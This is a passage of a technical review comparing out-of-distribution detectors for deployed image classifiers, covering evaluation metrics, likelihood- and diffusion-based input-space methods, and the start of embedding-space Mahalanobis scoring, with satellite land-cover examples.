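# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed vision models: input-space and embedding-space methods compared

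## What a detector of unfamiliar images does, and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, a deployed land-cover classifier trained on images of European farmland may receive an image of the Sahara. An ordinary classifier will still assign that image to one of its training classes, often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector is an additional component that gives every incoming image a suspicion score, so that a person or a program can set the doubtful ones aside.

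Most research on out-of-distribution detection uses everyday photographs. Work on satellite and aerial images is recent. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) could name only two earlier papers.

### One tile through a model

One example is the land-cover classifier that Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) trained in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*. The classifier is a ResNet50, a standard image network, and its data came from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 labelled tiles from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Each tile has 13 spectral bands, which record every pixel's brightness at different wavelengths, and one of ten labels, such as forest, pasture, river or residential.

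A tile enters the network as a grid of numbers, which successive layers transform. The last hidden layer outputs a single vector, the tile's embedding, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet50. A final classification layer turns the embedding into ten class scores, and the softmax function rescales those into ten probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) writes the probabilities as softmax(*c*(*e*(*x*))), where *x* is the image, *e* the part of the network that computes the embedding and *c* the classification layer.

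The network computes an embedding from the tile and class scores from the embedding, and a detector can take its measurement at any of these three points. An input-space detector uses the tile's pixels and bands, known facts about the scene such as its location, or a generative model of these. An embedding-space detector compares the tile's embedding with those of the training tiles, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. An output-based detector uses the class scores, and the simplest treats a low top probability as suspicious. A detector that measures at a later point cannot use information the network has already discarded.

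### Which differences count

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different one. Definitions vary in how different the two distributions must be. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts new data as OOD if the joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) of images *X* and labels *Y* differs at all from that of the training data. A region with twice the usual share of forest would then be OOD, even though each of its tiles could belong to the training set. Ekim and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, and a detector that examines one tile at a time has little chance of finding it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second edition of a public benchmark, uses a much stricter definition. It counts a distribution as OOD only if almost all of its probability falls where the reference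 distribution has practically none, as with a photograph of a car and a dataset of animals.

Two kinds of change recur in the literature. In a domain shift, or covariate shift, the classes stay the same while the place, season, sensor or imaging conditions change. *P*(*X*) changes, but *P*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of each label given the image, does not. Ekim and colleagues created a domain shift by splitting EuroSAT at a line of longitude, training on western Europe and testing on eastern Europe. In a semantic shift, images show classes that were absent from training. To create one, Ekim and colleagues trained on nine EuroSAT classes and tested on the tenth. For example, they tested a model trained without the sea-and-lake class on images of open water.

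*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new concepts and changed conditions as independent axes that call for separate detectors, such as one for an unknown concept like a bicycle and another for the change from day to night. In deployment the two often occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that one operational change can bring both. For example, a crop-mapping model that moves to another continent meets new soils and new crops at once. The distinction also depends on the list of classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) observes that snow is background in some datasets and a label in ImageNet-21K, a very large photograph collection. Similarly, snow on a wheat field is a seasonal change for one map and a land-cover class for another.

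Researchers also disagree on whether a detector should flag domain shift. Ekim and colleagues count domain-shifted images as OOD, while Zhang and colleagues count them as ID, arguing that a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise it. A detector that flagged every forest tile from eastern Europe would therefore score well under the first definition and badly under the second. This makes an AUROC hard to interpret without knowing which shifts the experimenters counted as OOD.

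Near and far OOD describe distance from the training data, and usage of these terms varies too. Ekim and colleagues call a shift near when the images come from the same satellite source and only the season, region or atmosphere has changed, and far when the sensor or type of imagery is different. Le Bellier and Audebert count floods as near because a flooded town is a rare event at the edge of what the training images show. In the first edition of the photograph benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also differ visibly in style. For the second edition, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the datasets for ImageNet's 1,000 classes by meaning, so they sorted them by how easily existing detectors found them. Detectors' better results on far OOD in that part of the benchmark therefore follow from how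 the datasets were sorted.

### Score, threshold, AUROC and FPR95

Every detector in this literature computes a single score *S*(*x*) for an image *x* and compares it with a threshold λ. If *S*(*x*) ≥ λ, the detector flags the image as OOD; otherwise it accepts it as ID. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score marks a familiar image, but the method is otherwise the same.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image. Suppose three ID tiles score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD tiles score 3 and 5, with higher scores more suspicious. The OOD tile has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Equivalently, AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against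 the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scoring gives 50% on average.

An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rate OOD images as less suspicious than ID images. Le Bellier and Audebert found this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt version is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar image. They trained the autoencoder on satellite images from before a flood and tested whether it could detect images from afterwards. Its AUROC was between 21% and 28%, depending on the region and the measure of difference. Reversing the score would give 72% to 79%, but only someone who already knew the right direction could do this. In detecting a change of region, the same autoencoder with a pixel-by-pixel measure of error scored 84.9% in the German experiment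 and 28.3% in the Louisiana one, so neither direction would have worked for both.

An operator has to pick a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at one. It is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. The threshold depends on ID data alone, which suits deployment because operators can't collect the unfamiliar images of the future in advance. The share of OOD images missed at that threshold can vary widely between datasets. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, an output-based detector, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of those photographs, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one OOD dataset, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third,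 which showed house numbers. The AUROC on the house numbers was still 89.9%, which gives little indication that ODIN missed about half of them at this threshold.

A threshold that works well in one place may also work badly in another. Le Bellier and Audebert used a detector trained on German images to separate pre-flood from post-flood images of Louisiana. Its AUROC was 94.6%, compared with 94.5% for a detector trained on Louisiana. But the German-trained detector reconstructed all Louisiana images less well, flooded or not, which shifted the whole range of scores, so the threshold had to change too. AUROC doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on the order of the scores.

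FPR95 stands for "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive. If ID images are positive, the metric is the one just described. If OOD images are positive, the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images, and the metric is the share of ID images flagged at that threshold. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) gives the two versions separate names and criticizes studies that cite one another while switching between them without explanation. The original ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), treats ID as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). OpenOOD switched between editions, from ID as positive (Yang and colleagues) to OOD as positive (Zhang and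 colleagues). AUROC is the same either way, provided that the sign of the score changes along with the choice of class. Here, FPR95 without qualification means the version with ID as positive.

### From a metric to a pile of alarms

Suppose an agency runs 10,000 tiles through its model and 100 of them are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID tiles, and FPR95 is 20%, a respectable figure. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 ID tiles, which makes 495 false alarms. It also flags 80 of the 100 OOD tiles and accepts the other 20. Of the 575 flagged tiles, 80 are OOD, so about 14% of the alarms are real.

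The cause is the rarity of OOD tiles, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes into account. With the same detector and the same threshold, only the mix of tiles need change:

| OOD tiles among 10,000 | False alarms | Detections | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 495 | 80 | 20 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 800 | 200 | 64% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 94% |

Benchmarks often mix ID and OOD images far more evenly than an operator would see, so their results can look like the bottom row while daily use looks like the top row. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) warns that AUROC is a poor guide when the two classes differ greatly in frequency, and recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives in the data, so with OOD as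 the positive class, the baseline in the agency's case would be 1%, compared with 50% for AUROC.

Under the other reading of FPR95, the 20% is the share of ID tiles flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD tiles. The detector would then find 95 of the 100 OOD tiles but also raise 1,980 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

### Another distribution, or a wrong answer?

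People use these detectors to learn whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data or whether the model will be wrong about it, and they often conflate the two goals. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an early and influential paper, treated them as separate tasks and tested the model's highest class probability on each.

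Under semantic shift, it hardly matters whether a detector is scored on finding unfamiliar images or on finding the model's errors. A nine-class model with no class for water cannot label a sea tile correctly, so every OOD tile is also an error. Under domain shift the two can differ, because a forest tile from eastern Europe still has a correct label among the ten classes, and the model may well assign it. Ekim and colleagues applied their detector to a model that outlines farm fields, on 1,200 patches sampled from land across the world. It flagged patches from deserts and glaciers more often than others, as expected, since the training data showed mostly moist farmland. But the field model sorts pixels into field, field boundary and background, and a glacier is all background. If the model labels it that way, the detector has correctly flagged an unfamiliar image but wrongly signaled an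 error.

Classifiers also make errors on images with no distribution shift. Becktor and colleagues' baseline network classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. A land-cover model with the same accuracy would mislabel about 545 of the agency's 9,900 ID tiles. A perfect detector of distribution shift would flag all 100 OOD tiles and none of those 545.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors do not strictly address even the first question, whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Embedding-space methods measure whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, and output-based methods measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign. A tile that is half river and half highway can leave a model unsure even though nothing in it is unfamiliar, while a model that has learned only cars and trucks may confidently label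 a dog a truck. Only experiments can show how often such cases arise. To test how well a detector finds shifted images, researchers label each image ID or OOD and compute AUROC. To test how well it finds errors, they label each prediction right or wrong, and may draw a risk-coverage curve, which gives the error rate among the images left after the detector removes the most suspicious ones.

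## Detectors that work on the image itself

An operator can build an input-space detector without the classifier or class labels. The detector only needs a description of the training images to compare new ones against. That description can be a single number, such as average brightness, or a neural network that models every pixel.

### Simple statistics

The simplest score is the average of an image's pixel values, *S*(*x*) = (1/*d*) Σ *x*ᵢ, where *d* is the number of values in the image. It can work well when the operator knows what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. Le Bellier and Audebert used it as a baseline for finding clouds, which are brighter than most land. Their ID images were cloud-free Sentinel-2 tiles, 64 pixels square with three colour bands, and their OOD images were tiles with more than a tenth of their area covered by cloud. They compared average brightness with two scores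 from a diffusion model (a generative network explained below) trained on 8,000 cloud-free tiles.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | R² with cloud cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 88.3% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error | 85.1% | 29.1% | 49.4% |
| Diffusion model, LPIPS | 84.3% | 29.2% | 37.6% |

The last column shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between the score and the percentage of cloud, with 100% being a perfect fit. Average brightness had the best AUROC and tracked the amount of cloud most closely, but its FPR95 was clearly worse than that of either diffusion score. This is probably because a partly cloudy image of dark forest can have the same average brightness as a clear image of bare soil.

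A brightness score that flags bright tiles to find clouds would also miss unusually dark tiles, rating a burnt forest as more ordinary than the training data. Scoring the distance from the average training brightness would catch both extremes, but a tile with unfamiliar content and ordinary brightness would still pass. Measured attributes of a place can replace pixels. The dissimilarity index, for example, scores a location by how far attributes such as elevation or rainfall lie from those of the training locations.

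Compressed file size is another simple statistic. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compresses each image losslessly and divides the file's length in bits, |*C*(*x*)|, by the number of values in the image, *d*, to get *L*(*x*) = |*C*(*x*)|/*d*. A picture of a blank wall has a low *L*, and one of a crowded street has a high *L*. On its own, file size was a bad detector. With CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data, treating large files as suspicious gave an AUROC of 7.7%, because the house numbers are simpler and almost always compress better. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 did almost as badly.

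### Likelihood under a generative model

That network was a generative model, which learns a probability distribution *p*(*x*) over images. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the training images and requires no labels. A detector scores a new image by its negative log-likelihood, −log *p*(*x*), because an image unlike the training data should have low probability. The idea dates from the 1990s, but networks that modeled photographs well enough to try it, such as PixelCNN++ (2017) and Glow (2018), came much later.

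PixelCNN++ treats an image as a sequence of pixels. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability distribution over the possible values, given all the pixels before it, and the detector looks up the probability of the value that the pixel really has. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum over its pixels:

log *p*(*x*) = Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Glow is a long chain of invertible steps that turn an image into a vector *f*(*x*) of the same size. Training moves the vectors of the training images towards a simple bell-shaped distribution *p*_Z. To score an image, the detector computes its vector, looks up the density there, and corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around the image:

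log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

Researchers usually report −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by *d*, the number of pixel values in the image (3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image). The result, in bits per dimension, is the average number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need to store each value. When Serrà and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 2.21 bits per value. Random noise averaged 8.22, slightly more than the 8 bits an uncompressed value takes. Photographs of house numbers averaged only 1.19, and images of one solid colour 0.25, so the model assigned both a much higher probability than new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

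Likelihood gave an AUROC of 8.3% for house numbers with both PixelCNN++ and Glow. Its AUROC exceeded 67% on only one of eleven OOD datasets, random noise. An image's likelihood depends heavily on how simple the image is. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was between −0.90 and −0.96. Researchers have since tried to correct the likelihood, or have replaced it with a different score.

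### Correcting the likelihood

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that an image consists of background and meaningful content, and tried to cancel out the background. They trained one model on the ID images as usual. Then they made damaged copies of those images by replacing each pixel, with some probability μ, by a random different value, and trained a second model of the same design on the copies. The damage destroys shapes but leaves much of the overall statistics intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

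LLR(*x*) = log *p*_θ(*x*) − log *p*_θ₀(*x*)

Here θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ is the background model, and a low score suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. Suppose both models give a black pixel in the margin a probability of 0.9. That pixel adds nothing to the score. If a pixel on the edge of a sleeve has a probability of 0.2 under the ordinary model and 0.05 under the background model, it adds log₂(0.2/0.05) = 2 bits.

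"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" ran one test with Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes on black, as ID data and MNIST, handwritten digits on black, as OOD data. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 8.9%. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, it raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.0%. The method was first developed to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria, where the gain was smaller, from 62.6% to 75.5%.

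The ratio has two practical difficulties. First, the operator has to choose μ. Ren and colleagues chose it using a separate set of OOD images, although they found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 mostly worked and that simulated OOD data could be used instead. Second, the split into background and content may suit some images better than others. A shirt on a black background separates cleanly, but in a land-cover tile the content is often the texture that fills the whole frame, and the ratio may cancel it out.

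Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. A file of *n* bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images that nobody has to train. Their score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per value:

*S*(*x*) = −ℓ(*x*) − *L*(*x*), where ℓ(*x*) = (1/*d*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A high *S* is suspicious. The numbers in this example are invented, though the second column is close to the real averages for PixelCNN++:

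| Image | Bits per value under the model, −ℓ | Bits per value as a compressed file, *L* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a frog (ID) | 2.2 | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| Photograph of a house number (OOD) | 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

The model needs one bit per value less for the house number than for the frog. Over 3,072 values this makes the house number 2³⁰⁷² times as probable, so a detector that used likelihood alone would flag the frog first. But the compressor also stores the house number in few bits. The model uses 1.8 fewer bits per value than the compressor on the frog (a score of −1.8) and only 0.7 fewer on the house number (−0.7), which suggests that it has learned something specific about pictures like the frog. If 95% of ID photographs score below −1.0 and the operator sets the threshold there, the detector accepts the frog and flags the house number.

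Serrà and colleagues also suggest flagging any image with *S* above zero, which means that the compressor stores it in fewer bits than the model would. This simpler rule would flag neither picture in the example, so taking the threshold from ID scores is safer.

With Glow and the FLIF image compressor, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%, and for traffic signs from 60.9% to 93.1%. It helped much less when the OOD images were ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with different classes, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow and only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. On TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, the AUROC with PixelCNN++ fell from 64.2% to 58.9%.

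Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free, but its performance can depend heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. They also cite a published result of 99.1% on house numbers for Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's embeddings. The corrected likelihood therefore nearly matched embedding-space detectors on this pair of datasets, without using labels.

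A different correction relies on the fact that the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all samples belong to the typical set, which contains the outcomes with roughly the average log-probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that ID images lie in a model's typical set, which is not necessarily where its density is highest. Their test therefore checks whether the likelihood of new images is typical of the model, so it can flag a solid-colour image for being too probable.

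Serrà and colleagues tried a version of this idea for single images, *T*(*x*) = |ℓ̄ − ℓ(*x*)|, where ℓ̄ is the average log-likelihood. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 96.3% on solid colours and 84.5% on house numbers, but only 45.8% on photographs of celebrities' faces, because an unfamiliar image can easily have an ordinary likelihood. The test of Nalisnick and colleagues works on batches of images of the same type. Serrà and colleagues report that its AUROC on house numbers was 42.0% with batches of two, about half that of their single-image version, and do not explain the gap.

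Batching is easier for satellite operators than for most users because their tiles arrive grouped by scene. But each batch must contain images of one kind, since averaging over a scene of ordinary fields can hide a single flooded valley.

Diffusion models have become the usual generative models for this task, and PixelCNN++ and Glow now serve mainly as baselines. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) found that image complexity also distorts a diffusion model's likelihood estimate, especially the part that comes from low noise levels. They proposed a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio for diffusion models, with results comparable to those of the best generative detectors of the time. Li and colleagues found that the uncorrected training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a newer type of image generator,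 can still fail badly as a detector.

### Rebuilding the image

All the other diffusion-based detectors that Goodier and Campbell knew of used reconstruction. A reconstruction detector damages or compresses an image, has a model rebuild it, and scores the difference between the original *x* and the rebuilt version x̂:

*S*(*x*) = *d*(*x*, x̂)

Here *d* is some measure of difference between two images. The model has only learned to rebuild ID images, so it should make larger errors on other images.

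Older detectors of this kind used autoencoders. An encoder network turns the image into a short vector, a decoder network turns the vector back into an image, and training minimises the squared difference between the two images. Le Bellier and Audebert's autoencoder compressed each patch of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values, into a vector of 512 numbers. They built it by removing the skip connections from their diffusion model's network, because these would have let details of the image bypass the short vector.

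The length of that vector involves a trade-off. If it is too short, the autoencoder rebuilds everything badly, and if it is too long, it rebuilds unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Le Bellier and Audebert chose 512 because it gave the best reconstructions on held-out data, which isn't necessarily the length that detects best. This was the autoencoder that rated images from after a flood as less suspicious than images from before it. They also tried adding a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance *D*_M of the short vector *E*(*x*) from the average training vector:

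*S*(*x*) = α *D*_M(*E*(*x*)) + β ‖*x* − x̂‖

The weights α and β put the two terms on a similar scale. The first term is an embedding-space score, so the combined score uses both approaches.

Diffusion models replaced autoencoders in this role, and Graham and colleagues published a diffusion-based detector in 2023. Training a diffusion model requires no labels. It adds random noise ε of strength *t* to an ID image *x*, and the network *D*_θ learns to recover the original by minimising the average of ‖*D*_θ(*x* + ε) − *x*‖² over many images and noise strengths.

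Le Bellier and Audebert describe a one-step version of the detector. The operator fixes a noise strength *t*₀, adds noise of that strength to the new image, runs the network once to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Because the noise is random, the detector repeats this with several draws and takes the average. With the sign arranged so that a high score is suspicious, the formula is:

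*S*(*x*) = E[ *d*(*D*_θ(*x* + ε), *x*) ], with ε drawn from *N*(0, *t*₀²*I*)

Adding noise serves the same purpose as the autoencoder's short vector, since both remove information that the model must fill in from what it learned in training. Unlike the length of the vector, *t*₀ can be changed without training a new model. Its value affects what the score measures, because diffusion models settle the overall structure of an image at high noise and the details at low noise. With a little noise, most of the image survives and the score mainly reflects fine texture. If the noise is high, the model has to generate much of the image, and even a familiar image may come back different.

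The two diffusion rows in the cloud table come from this one-step score. Le Bellier and Audebert also designed ODEED, a scorer that follows a fixed path into noise and back, so random draws don't affect the result.

### Pixel error and LPIPS

The measure of difference *d* affects what a reconstruction detector can find. The usual choice is the mean squared error, (1/*d*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where the *d* in the fraction is again the number of values. It compares each pixel with the pixel in the same position, so a small shift can produce a larger error than losing the pattern entirely. For example, a ploughed field might appear as stripes one pixel wide, alternating between brightness 0 and 1. If the model reproduces the stripes but shifts them across by one pixel, every pixel is wrong by 1 and the error is 1, the maximum. If it returns a uniform grey of 0.5, the error is only 0.25.

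LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, was designed in 2018 to match human judgements of similarity better. It runs both images through a network that learned to classify photographs, often AlexNet, and compares the activations at several layers. In outline:

LPIPS(*x*, x̂) = Σ over layers *l* of the average over positions of ‖*w*_l ⊙ (*a*_l(*x*) − *a*_l(x̂))‖²

Here *a*_l(*x*) is the normalised activation at layer *l*, *w*_l is a set of weights fitted to human judgements, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A shifted field would usually produce activations similar to the original's, while a plain grey one would not.

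A detector that measures reconstruction error with LPIPS is partly an embedding-space method, because it rebuilds the image in pixels but uses a network's embeddings to judge the result. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a learned measure inherits the blind spots of its network. LPIPS may therefore miss changes in texture, fine detail or slight warping if its network gives them little weight.

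LPIPS may at least have different blind spots from the classifier, because it uses a separate network with different training. That network also expects three colour bands, which limits its use on satellite images. Le Bellier and Audebert used only three-band images in their experiments. With 13-band Sentinel-2 data, LPIPS would leave out ten bands unless the operator fed them in separately, and a change that appears only in the infrared could go unnoticed.

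### Scoring the whole denoising path

A one-step detector depends on one noise strength and one measure of difference, while more recent detectors use information from the whole path from clean image to noise. Jaziri and colleagues describe some early examples. Heng, Soh and colleagues (2024) looked for anomalies in the denoising path of a single diffusion model, and Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) added up mismatches between noisy and denoised feature maps across the denoising steps.

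The method that Jaziri and colleagues propose, DISC, keeps many measurements instead of adding them up:

1. Train a diffusion model on unlabelled ID images.
2. Add noise to the new image at *N* different strengths σ, and have the model denoise each version. They used 20 strengths for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
3. At each strength, compute *M* measures of difference, φ_σ⁽ᵐ⁾(*x*) = *d*⁽ᵐ⁾(*x*_σ, *D*_σ(*x*_σ)), where *x*_σ is the noisy image and *D*_σ(*x*_σ) the denoised one.
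4. Join the results into one vector of *N* × *M* numbers.
5. Score the vector with an isolation forest that has learned from ID vectors only. An isolation forest splits data at random, again and again, and rates a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

The formula compares the denoised image with the noisy one, but according to the implementation notes, several of the measures compare the denoised image with the original. The measures include pixel error, LPIPS and SSIM, an older method that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. Another measure, local complexity, tracks how stable a network's internal activations are under small changes. The rest compare histograms of texture and of fine and coarse detail, and need no trained network. Jaziri and colleagues added these histogram measures to catch differences that LPIPS misses.

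The experiments show that the best measure depends strongly on the images. The table gives AUROCs for detectors with ImageNet photographs as in-distribution data. The texture column uses local binary patterns, which describe each pixel by whether its neighbours are brighter or darker than it is.

| OOD images | Pixel error | LPIPS | Texture | DISC, all measures | Mahalanobis (embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
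| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 47.4% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| Butterflies | 98.3% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.8% | 83.7% | 95.6% | 80.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet photographs with a black patch | 48.2% | 68.5% | 89.8% | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-O, natural outliers | 61.1% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Mirrored ImageNet photographs | 50.5% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 48.2% |

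Pixel error detected butterflies almost perfectly but did no better than chance on photographs with a black patch. LPIPS did no better than chance on handwritten digits. In the first four rows, some single measure matched or beat the full combination, so an operator who knew which shift to expect would do at least as well with that measure alone. Without that knowledge, the combination is safer. It averaged about 73% over all eight OOD datasets in this comparison, against about 65% for the best detector that used the classifier. None of the detectors in the table detected mirrored photographs, but this is a minor limitation because most photographs are just as plausible in mirror image.

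The advantage did not hold on CIFAR-10, where DISC averaged 82.6%, slightly below Mahalanobis distance (84.2%) but well above a diffusion detector that used only pixel error (75.3%). Jaziri and colleagues tested DISC only on photographs of up to 64 by 64 pixels and on tables of numbers, so its value for satellite images is unknown.

DISC is also meant to tell different kinds of shift apart, since an operator might want to discard a corrupted tile but collect labels for a new crop. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small classifier on the DISC vectors to recognise which kind of OOD image each came from, which requires labelled examples of every kind. It was right 62.0% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 33.7% for the same classifier using the scores of all the ordinary detectors together. On CIFAR-10 the two were practically equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%.

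### Training data, labels and cost per image

These detectors can flag unfamiliar images without class labels, but they all need in-distribution images, and the generative ones need thousands. They differ more in their tuning and in how many times they run the network for each image.

| Detector | What the operator trains | Data for tuning | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | Nothing | None | One sum over the pixels |
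| Likelihood (PixelCNN++, Glow) | One generative model | None | One pass |
| Background likelihood ratio | Two generative models | Some OOD images, real or simulated | Two passes |
| Complexity correction | One generative model | None | One pass and one file compression |
| Typicality test | One generative model | None | One pass, then a comparison for each batch |
| Autoencoder | One autoencoder | Held-out ID images for the vector length | One pass |
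| One-step diffusion | One diffusion model | Held-out images for *t*₀ | One pass per noise draw |
| DISC | One diffusion model and an isolation forest | None for flagging | 10 to 20 denoising passes, with several measurements after each |

Each LPIPS comparison adds two passes through its own network. The tuning column doesn't show that an operator who picks *t*₀ by its AUROC needs example OOD images, even though the appeal of these detectors is that they work without any.

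Training these detectors takes hours to days. Serrà and colleagues needed hours on one consumer graphics card for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Le Bellier and Audebert needed about 48 hours for patches of 256 by 256. If an agency has 10,000 tiles, the classifier makes 10,000 passes, and DISC with 20 noise strengths would add at least 200,000 passes through a diffusion model. Jaziri and colleagues compare the computation DISC needs to that of running several classifiers on every image, and consider it worthwhile mainly when the operator wants to know the kind of shift. A detector that uses the classifier's embedding avoids most of this work, because the classifier computes the embedding anyway.

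## Detectors that work on a network's internal representation

An embedding-space detector needs a trained network, and the deployed classifier will usually do. The operator freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and builds the detector in three steps:

1. Run every training image *x* through the network once and keep its embedding *z* = *e*(*x*).
2. Reduce these embeddings to a few statistics, such as an average for each class, or keep them all. Researchers call a full collection a feature bank.
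3. Compute the embedding of each new image and score the image by its distance from the stored data.

Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that practitioners usually cannot retrain a large pretrained network, so a detector that leaves the network unchanged is attractive. For such a detector, the main choices are how to measure distance and which network and layer to take the embedding from.

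### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated entries, and the training embeddings centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so the point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9. The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the centre in Euclidean distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is three.

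Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the embeddings of a classifier. For each class *c* they computed the mean embedding μ_c of its training images. They also computed one covariance matrix *V*, shared by all classes, which records how embeddings spread around the mean of their own class. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

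MD_c(*z*) = (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

*S*(*x*) = min over *c* of MD_c(*z*)

The Mahalanobis detector models the embeddings *z* of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance *V* shared by all classes. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption by relating it to the softmax layer. Up to a constant, the log-density of *z* under class *c* is −½ *z*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*z* + μ_cᵀ*V*⁻¹*z* − ½ μ_cᵀ*V*⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes. This leaves a linear function of *z* for each class, which is what a softmax layer computes before normalizing.

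That makes Gaussian embeddings plausible but doesn't prove that a real network produces them. The derivation does explain why Mahalanobis distance can flag images that the class probabilities miss. The cancelled term grows when *z* moves away from all the classes at once.

### Subtracting the background

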